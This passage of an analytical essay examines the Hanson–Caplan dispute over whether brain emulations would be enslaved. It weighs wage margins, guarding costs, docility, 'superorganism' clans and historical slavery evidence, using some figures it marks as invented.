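Hanson's conclusion therefore holds at 1 percent and fails at 300 percent. At 10 percent, his own guess, whether it holds depends on the size of the firm.

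The example probably overstates the cost of bondage, because firms that hire ems would need security too. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, the stealing of a copy, and to take precautions against it. If the smaller firm would spend $9 million a year to keep thieves out anyway, bondage would add only $1.20 per copy. With wages 10 percent above running costs, owning a copy would then cost only 20 cents a year more than hiring one.

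A reader who commented on Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias argued that the cost of guarding ems would easily cancel the gain from owning them. If ems earned only 0.1 percent above subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 percent of an em's upkeep would use up the whole surplus, and even a slight customer preference for free labor would then make ownership unprofitable. The same reader suggested that owners could save money by raising one em under harsh punishment, copying it, and only pretending that they would punish the copies. This would spread the cost of the original em's training across all the copies.

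How well owned copies work could easily matter more than the cost of guarding them. At the larger firm, the gain of 70 cents is about 6 percent of a worker's $11 output. If owned copies produced 7 percent less than hired ones, the firm would do better to hire. But if it could force them to produce 10 percent more, it would gain another $1.10 per copy, more than it saves on wages. Domar chose to leave out the longer hours an owner can demand. Hanson expects free ems to be workaholics who might work 12 hours of each day they experience, which would leave an owner less to gain by pushing them to work more.

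Owners might gain the most from refusing ems rest. As Hanson explained to io9, an em that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four, so each hour of work takes three hours of running time. A copy that ends after its eight-hour shift costs a third as much per hour worked. Hanson thinks most em workers would be such short-lived copies and would accept it. If he is right, owners would have the same costs as employers of free minds. If free minds refused, an owner who forced his copies to end after each shift could undercut them by up to two-thirds, a far larger advantage than Hanson's 10 percent.

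### Slavery without profit

Hanson's claim is about profit, but slavery could continue even if owners lost their profits. Suppose every large firm can run an owned copy for $10.30 a year, including guarding, while free copies ask for $11. The firms would run more owned copies and compete for customers until each owned copy brought in only about $10.30 a year. Owners would then make little money from slavery, but free copies that still asked for $11 would have lost their jobs to slaves.

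When slaves were profitable, competition raised their price, because planters could not create workers at will. Owners of emulations could copy templates to get more workers, so competition would more easily lower the price of the work.

Free minds could also outcompete enslaved ones by accepting lower wages. If one capable person would let copies work for $10.20, those copies would displace the slaves, and by Hanson's reasoning such people would multiply. So the result depends on whether the smallest margin above subsistence that a capable free mind would accept is less than the lowest cost of guarding an enslaved one. If it is, the worker's poverty protects it from slavery, as Domar's phrase implies.

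### Before wages fall

Wages would not fall to subsistence as soon as the first emulation ran. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) predicted that running uploads would become profitable while employers still paid human workers well, and well before most people could afford a scan that left their brains intact. He concluded that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects and would have an advantage in filling jobs. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he also expects machines to raise human wages at first, and to lower them only once computers can take over most jobs.

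The gap between wages and running costs could therefore be at its widest early on. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Wage for a year's work | Running cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emulations on expensive hardware | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheap hardware, but few templates | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Many competing templates | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Wages near subsistence | $11 | $10 | $1 |

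In the second row, a company with only 1,000 copies could spend $10 million a year on guarding and still gain $40 million by owning them. Companies would also be deciding at about this time what rights copies should have, and lobbying governments about those rights. Caplan writes in his newsletter, Bet On It, that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions those copies woke up in.

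Hanson argues that investors could collect much of the gain without owning anyone, because a copy could borrow the money for its scan and hardware and repay it from its wages. In 1994 he thought lenders could receive a large fraction of upload wages if uploads competed with each other and the law allowed it. He added that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated classes are more likely to rebel. Loans can also lead to bondage, though they don't have to.

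Hanson could also argue that the dangerous period would be short, because he expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks. But it could be long for the copies. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience a month as more than eighty years. The earliest copies would probably run more slowly because hardware would still be expensive, but some of them might still never reach the period of low wages that was expected to free them.

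Bondage can also outlast the conditions that created it, as it did in Russia. An owner who already had templates, guards and contracts in place would weigh the cost of keeping slaves against the cost of switching to hired workers, and so would tend to keep the slaves.

### Who collects the rent on a rare talent

Hanson thinks 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person, would earn most wages in the em economy. Some of these clans would still be better at certain jobs than anyone else. The extra income from such a talent is a rent, a payment above what it takes to get the work done.

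Suppose that copies of most accountants produce work worth $11 a year, copies of one exceptional accountant produce work worth $15, and each copy costs $10 a year to run. If anyone may start copies of the exceptional accountant, competition between those copies lowers prices for customers. If one party controls the template, it can limit the number of copies and charge almost $4 a year more for each than a copy of an ordinary accountant would earn. With a million copies, that is nearly $4 million a year.

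The rent goes to whoever controls the template, which could be a company or the clan itself. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of uploads might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control the price. A single copy would then no longer be free to copy itself.

A company could collect the rent from copies that were legally free if it had the exclusive right to start new ones, much as a publisher has the exclusive right to print a book. It could charge employers a fee for every copy it started, and no one would have to guard the copies at work. But the law would have to forbid the copies to duplicate themselves. At subsistence wages, an owner might therefore free the copies and keep only the right to make new ones from the template.

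Rents would shrink if a second accountant became as good as the first, since Hanson's wage formula requires only two productive ems to compete for a job. Rents would last longest in work where no one could find or train an equally good worker.

Training costs would tempt thieves in a similar way. If there is work for only 1,000 copies of a specialist whose training cost $1 million and stays useful for a year, each must earn about $1,010, of which $1,000 pays for the training. An owner who paid for the training gains nothing from this larger wage, because the extra $1,000 only covers what he spent. Someone who stole a trained copy would keep the $1,000.

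Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places. He thought uploads might prefer bodies whose skulls would self-destruct if anyone broke in. His later warning was about minimum wages, but wages can exceed running costs for other reasons, and thieves would have the same incentive to steal copies. Low wages would protect ordinary workers in crowded jobs much better than specialists.

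### Owners who want something besides profit

Domar added in a note that slavery may persist even in an overpopulated society. Owners might keep slaves for social prestige, as a relic of the time when slavery was profitable, or because a slave is more reliable than a hired worker. But he also thought a landowner could more easily choose the best of several free applicants than the best of the slaves or serfs protected by custom.

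Hiring would largely lose the advantage of letting a firm choose among workers, because an owner could test copies of many people and keep the best template. Reliability could matter more than it did on a farm. If a firm hired all its workers from one clan, they would share the same memories and grievances, and might all stop work on the same day. A firm that owned its template could start a replacement without bargaining with anyone.

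Prestige seems a weaker motive. Owning a slave who cost a thousand dollars showed that the owner was rich, but almost anyone could afford a copy for $10 a year. Hanson told io9 that rich people might instead show off human servants, who would be expensive. An owner might still boast about owning a famous mind that nobody else could get.

Some owners would want power. Hanson pointed out in the same interview that a thief could torture a stolen copy for its secrets or use it to compete with the original, and that even a credible threat to do so would give the thief great power. These gains would not depend on the copy's wage. A banker's copy might know passwords worth millions, and its original might pay a large ransom to get it back.

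Cruelty is the hardest motive to answer with Domar's argument, because cheap copying would make it far less expensive to indulge. A person with the love of domineering that Adam Smith saw in slaveholders could run a thousand copies for $10,000 a year without asking them to do any useful work. If one person in a million did so, in a world of 8 billion people, there would be 8 million such copies. That number is only an illustration, but low wages would do nothing to reduce it.

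### Freedom on a subsistence wage

Workers might not gain much from being free, even where an employer had no reason to own them. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his view that AI minds might live much like slaves even if they were not literally enslaved. A commenter, evidently Hanson, replied that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave". He wrote that most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves did, and that emulations would be free of hunger, cold and sickness and have surroundings we would see as luxurious.

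Another commenter asked what the difference was, since poor people can rarely travel and must often do work they hate for someone else. The reply was that poverty does not require anyone to work for others, and that most poor people in history were not employees. This is true of a peasant who can feed himself from his own plot, but less true of an em, who has to keep paying for hardware. In Hanson's scenario, as Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes it, an em who could no longer earn enough to subsist would die by erasure.

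At Hanson's 10 percent, a free em that costs $10 a year to run earns $11, so it can spend about 33 days a year without working. That is enough to leave a bad employer and take a month to find another about once a year. If it earned only 1 percent above its costs, it could afford less than four days a year without work, so it would rarely dare to quit even though it was legally free to.

An em could make its savings last longer by running slowly. Hanson expects the cost of hardware to be roughly proportional to speed, so an em at a thousandth of human speed would cost one cent a year to run, and savings of $1 would last a century. The em would experience only about five weeks in that time, but it would still exist, and wages or the law might have changed by then.

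Most of the benefits of freedom would not show up in an em's wage. A free em could refuse to be tortured or copied, and Hanson thinks ems would usually have the right to end their own lives. An owned copy might have none of these protections. Allen and colleagues estimate that American slaves also stood to gain more from choosing how hard to work than from keeping their earnings.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, declared himself his own master when he took his first paid job. He later wrote that there could be "a slavery of wages only a little less galling" than slavery itself, and that both had to end. He had experienced both slavery and paid work, and still considered paid work better.

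A copy's freedom would be cheap to buy, because the owner's profit is small compared with the copy's loss. At 5 percent interest, a copy that makes its owner a profit of 70 cents a year is worth about $14. A charity could pay that, but the owner would keep the template and start another copy right away. The charity would have to buy the template too, and buying all 100 million copies at the larger firm in the example would cost about $1.4 billion.

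## The dispute between Hanson and Caplan over enslaved emulations

Hanson's wage argument assumes that free ems would compete for jobs, but Caplan doubts that there would be many free ems. Hanson and Caplan, friends who both teach economics at George Mason University, argued about this in public from June to October 2016.

Caplan began the dispute with a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib. Hanson had written that employers' rare use of pain today suggests it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He also asked why companies wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint.

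Much of the book depends on that question. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if companies copied such people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and then lowered his estimate to 80 percent. By Hanson's count in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan had rejected 12 of the 19 claims he actually judged, or 63 percent. Six of those rejections came from Caplan's view that ems would have no personality in the human sense.

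### Caplan's case

Hanson described Caplan as believing that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected this to "a large majority" who would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", and gave his reasons:

- Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
- Without moral or legal barriers, the humans who controlled the first copies would do whatever paid best.
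- Testing copies would remove employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is ignorance of what each one can do.
- Humans would probably stay in control. Kindness would cost more as the em economy grew, and ems chosen for docility would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he does not find this prospect terrible. He thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and on Econlib in 2011 he compared robots to his toaster. But his economic argument does not depend on this doubt, because an em that behaved like a person would work harder under threat whether or not it felt anything. If he is wrong about consciousness, the outcome he describes would involve suffering on a larger scale than any slave system in history.

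He is much less calm about ems with ordinary human personalities. Ems would run so fast that many of their generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, the chance over 100 generations would be

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 percent

Caplan therefore counts on the ems' docility to keep humans safe as well as rich. After he debated Hanson in New York in October, Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson had admitted there was a 30 percent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

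### Four ways to control a worker

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias with a summary of research on slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, which owners have combined in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the owner controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Pain, actions and income | Galley rowers, miners, cotton pickers |
| Mixed control | The job itself, but the worker decides many details and keeps some income; pain is rare | Many domestic slaves |
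| Debt | A fixed payment, a share of income, or both; the worker mostly chooses the job and where to live | Some slaves in Southern cities |
| Ransom | Nothing, after selling the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates | Slaves who bought their freedom |

Hanson thinks full control would suit only a few jobs in an em economy. In complex work, the worker knows details that the owner does not, threats tend to impair the attention, tact or new ideas the job may depend on, and an angry worker can do more damage. Owners of slaves in such jobs therefore tended to use mixed control or debt. Hanson thinks these milder arrangements would probably work no better if the worker were also a slave, because slavery hurts motivation. He concludes that a loan "should be good enough".

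Roman masters' treatment of skilled slaves supports Hanson here. But mild treatment is not freedom, since a Roman manager with a peculium (property his master let him control) was still a slave.

An owner may also prefer an arrangement that produces less if it gives him more of the output. Suppose, using invented figures, that an em produces $100 above its running costs as a free borrower and pays its lender $10. As a slave under mixed control it produces only $80, but the owner keeps $50. The owner would choose slavery although it wastes $20. Caplan makes this point in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, saying that workers' credible threat to quit has "massive distributional effects". Hanson's best reply is that low wages would leave a free em with almost nothing for an owner to take, so his argument about motivation depends on his argument about wages.

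In *How to Pay to Exist*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists slavery among the ways the makers of new minds could recover their costs. He does not rely on goodwill to keep these minds free, and expects control to go to whoever can get the most value from it.

### Stalin's physicists

Caplan's main example of terror working in a complex job is the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists feared execution if they failed. Hanson had objected that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, whereas Stalin badly wanted the bomb and got it quickly.

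Caplan's example shows that frightened people can do difficult technical work. It does not show that fear worked better than rewards would have, because the Soviet state also gave its leading physicists money, houses and honors. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, also closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, so the scientists had less to invent than the example suggests.

Caplan accepts that slaveholders often added rewards to threats, and explains this by their ignorance of how much each slave could produce. If an owner threatened to kill every slave who produced less than the best tenth, he would have to kill nine in ten. Caplan expects owners of ems to make fewer such mistakes, because most ems would be copies of a small number of people.

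Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that humans could supervise ems that ran so fast. A human who checked on them once a day would see them once every three or four years of their time. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. He thought ems would have to manage other ems, and he expected them to treat their workers with the sympathy that human managers show. The history of plantations is less encouraging, since enslaved drivers enforced the pace of the gang.

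### How common slavery was

Part of Hanson's case is that slaves have usually been a minority. He put them at about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The Roman figure is reasonable, since the historian Kyle Harper also estimates about 10 percent for the late empire, although the share in Italy had been much higher at its peak.

Hanson's American figure is wrong. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the enslaved share of the population ranged from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Some border states had lower shares, but slaves made up about a third of the population across all the slave states in 1860. Hanson's figure is closer to their share of the entire United States population, about 13 percent.

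He also wrote that foragers had no slaves, but fishing peoples on the northwest coast of North America, such as the Haida and the Tlingit, kept slaves. His estimate that 0.3 percent of people are in slavery today fits the ILO's figure for forced labor.

Hanson dismissed sex as a motive for slaveholding because white men had fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the true share, and that in some interviews by Black researchers as many as 10 percent of former slaves said their father was white. Even a share of 1 or 2 percent could mean that many owners had fathered a slave, because most slaves lived in large groups with few owners. This matters to the dispute because men who own people for sex or power may not care which arrangement produces the most.

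Hanson suggested that poor credit markets might explain why Southern owners seldom turned slaves into debtors. Hansen objected that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. But lenders in those markets financed planters and could take the slaves as security. A slave who wanted to borrow the price of his own freedom had no property to pledge, so he may still have been unable to get a loan.

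### One mind for a whole sector

Even correct percentages would be weak evidence about ems. Hanson acknowledges that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved em could fill every job where slavery was profitable. The number of slaves would then depend on how many such jobs there were.

Suppose an em economy has a billion jobs and full control is cheapest in 2 percent of them. Owners would want 20 million slaves, almost twice as many as the slave ships landed in the Americas, and could start them all from one template. If slavery were cheapest in 60 percent of the jobs, the same file could supply 600 million. (The percentages are invented.)

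Caplan's argument depends on this point as much as Hanson's does. Caplan only has to show that a company could find a few people who would make profitable slaves, not that most people would. Copying also makes abolition harder. If the authorities freed all 20 million copies but missed one backup, an owner could start again from it.

But free workers who accept low wages benefit from copying in the same way, so copying does not in itself favor slavery. It magnifies the advantage of whichever arrangement is cheaper, even if that advantage is small.

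### Choosing minds that obey

Caplan thinks owners would choose docile minds to avoid spending anything on frightening them. He mentions that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", men who specialized in forcing slaves to submit. Frederick Douglass's master sent him to one, Edward Covey, in 1834. Douglass eventually fought back, and he escaped from slavery in 1838.

Hanson found no data on how docility affected slave prices, but two of his findings suggest that buyers valued it. They paid more for slaves sold with a guarantee against running away. They also paid less when an owner chose to sell than when he was forced to, perhaps because they suspected that a willing seller was getting rid of someone sick or troublesome.

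In *My Caplan Turing Test*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Owners would then have to pay for rebellions or use extremely docile workers, and he thinks either would put them at a disadvantage against employers of free ems. He notes that the most productive workers today are not docile, and that docility does not suit jobs that need initiative or persuasion. Personality researchers group it with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs.

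This evidence is about averages, and a company would need only one exception. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the talent for a job, and one in 1,000 of those is docile enough for Caplan's purposes. A world of 8 billion would have about 8,000 such people, or 800 if docility were ten times rarer among the talented. But if only 100,000 people had volunteered for scanning, the expected number would be 0.1 at the first rate, so a company would probably find nobody. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger for the first ems than for later ones.

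The argument that docility makes workers less useful is stronger for some jobs than for others. A docile accountant might be as good as any other, but a docile engineer might not tell her boss that his bridge was unsafe.

Hanson does not expect ems to be just like us, and thinks they could be somewhat more submissive and still be recognizably human. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, he observes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that workers today accept more ranking and orders than foragers would have.

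### Workers who would not need an owner

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes ems that, without being enslaved, would accept treatment most of us would call terrible. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a file of an em when it was rested and at its best. For each short task, the group would start a copy from this file and delete the copy afterward. If the job required learning something first, the group would save a new file once the em had learned it and make copies from that. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

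Most ems who cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted. But with wages close to the cost of hardware, a group that produced more could bid up the price of hardware until ems who were more selfish could no longer afford to run. Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the em population if nobody regulates the market. He adds that a country that banned them might fall behind one that did not.

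He thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might not mind being deleted if another copy carried on.

Shulman's proposal partly addresses Hanson's concern about rebellion. A group could test its copies' loyalty in staged situations, and a copy that lasted an hour would have little time to change its mind. But the copies in his proposal are loyal to one another. If an owner tried to run such a group for his own profit, millions of copies with the same aims might all refuse at once, which no planter ever faced.

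According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that makers might select AI minds that liked living much like slaves. A commenter, evidently Hanson, called it "fanciful" to select people who would donate everything to their employer, and added that ems on low wages would have little to donate. Another reader replied that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about the copy, because they would not think of it as themselves.

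This reply is troubling because a law against owning ems would not prevent the arrangement it describes. One person would agree to the work and another would do it, as when parents sold a child, though unlike the child, a willing em might never complain.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that if AI systems matter morally, there is a moral reason not to make ones that serve willingly, because doing so would impair their autonomy. His argument seems to apply more directly to a company that altered an em's mind to make it obedient than to one that copied a person who already liked to serve.

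### Whether anyone would care

Caplan thinks sympathy does much more than profit to restrain people from enslaving one another. He agrees that victors would enslave a thoroughly defeated enemy if they felt no sympathy. He also thinks sympathy explains why owners treated domestic slaves better than field slaves, and why they gave some slaves their freedom as a gift. The Louisiana records fit his view of these gifts, since masters there often seem to have freed their own children.

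Caplan expects humans to treat ems worse than animals, more like characters in a videogame. History suggests that ems could be enslaved even if humans saw them as human. Roman masters knew that their slaves were human, and the law made many of them citizens after they were freed. People can sympathize with slaves far away, as they did when Parliament abolished slavery in colonies that most of its members had never seen. But Barham, the owner of Mesopotamia, voted to abolish the slave trade while women on his estate were dying in the cane fields. Laws against enslaving ems would need inspectors to enforce them as well as sympathetic voters.

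In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would have to believe that ems were human and would be treated well, unless they were killed against their will. This is a good argument about the first volunteers, but in Hanson's own scenario companies soon scan the most promising young children, who could not bargain. He also admits he can't promise that attitudes towards slavery would stay the same.

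Caplan's claim that kindness would become more expensive as the economy grew is only partly right. If rest breaks reduce an em's output by a tenth, they do so whether there are a million ems or a trillion, and a richer society could better afford the loss. But owners would have more money at stake, and so more reason to lobby against any law that required rest breaks, much as the states that held most American slaves went to war to keep them.
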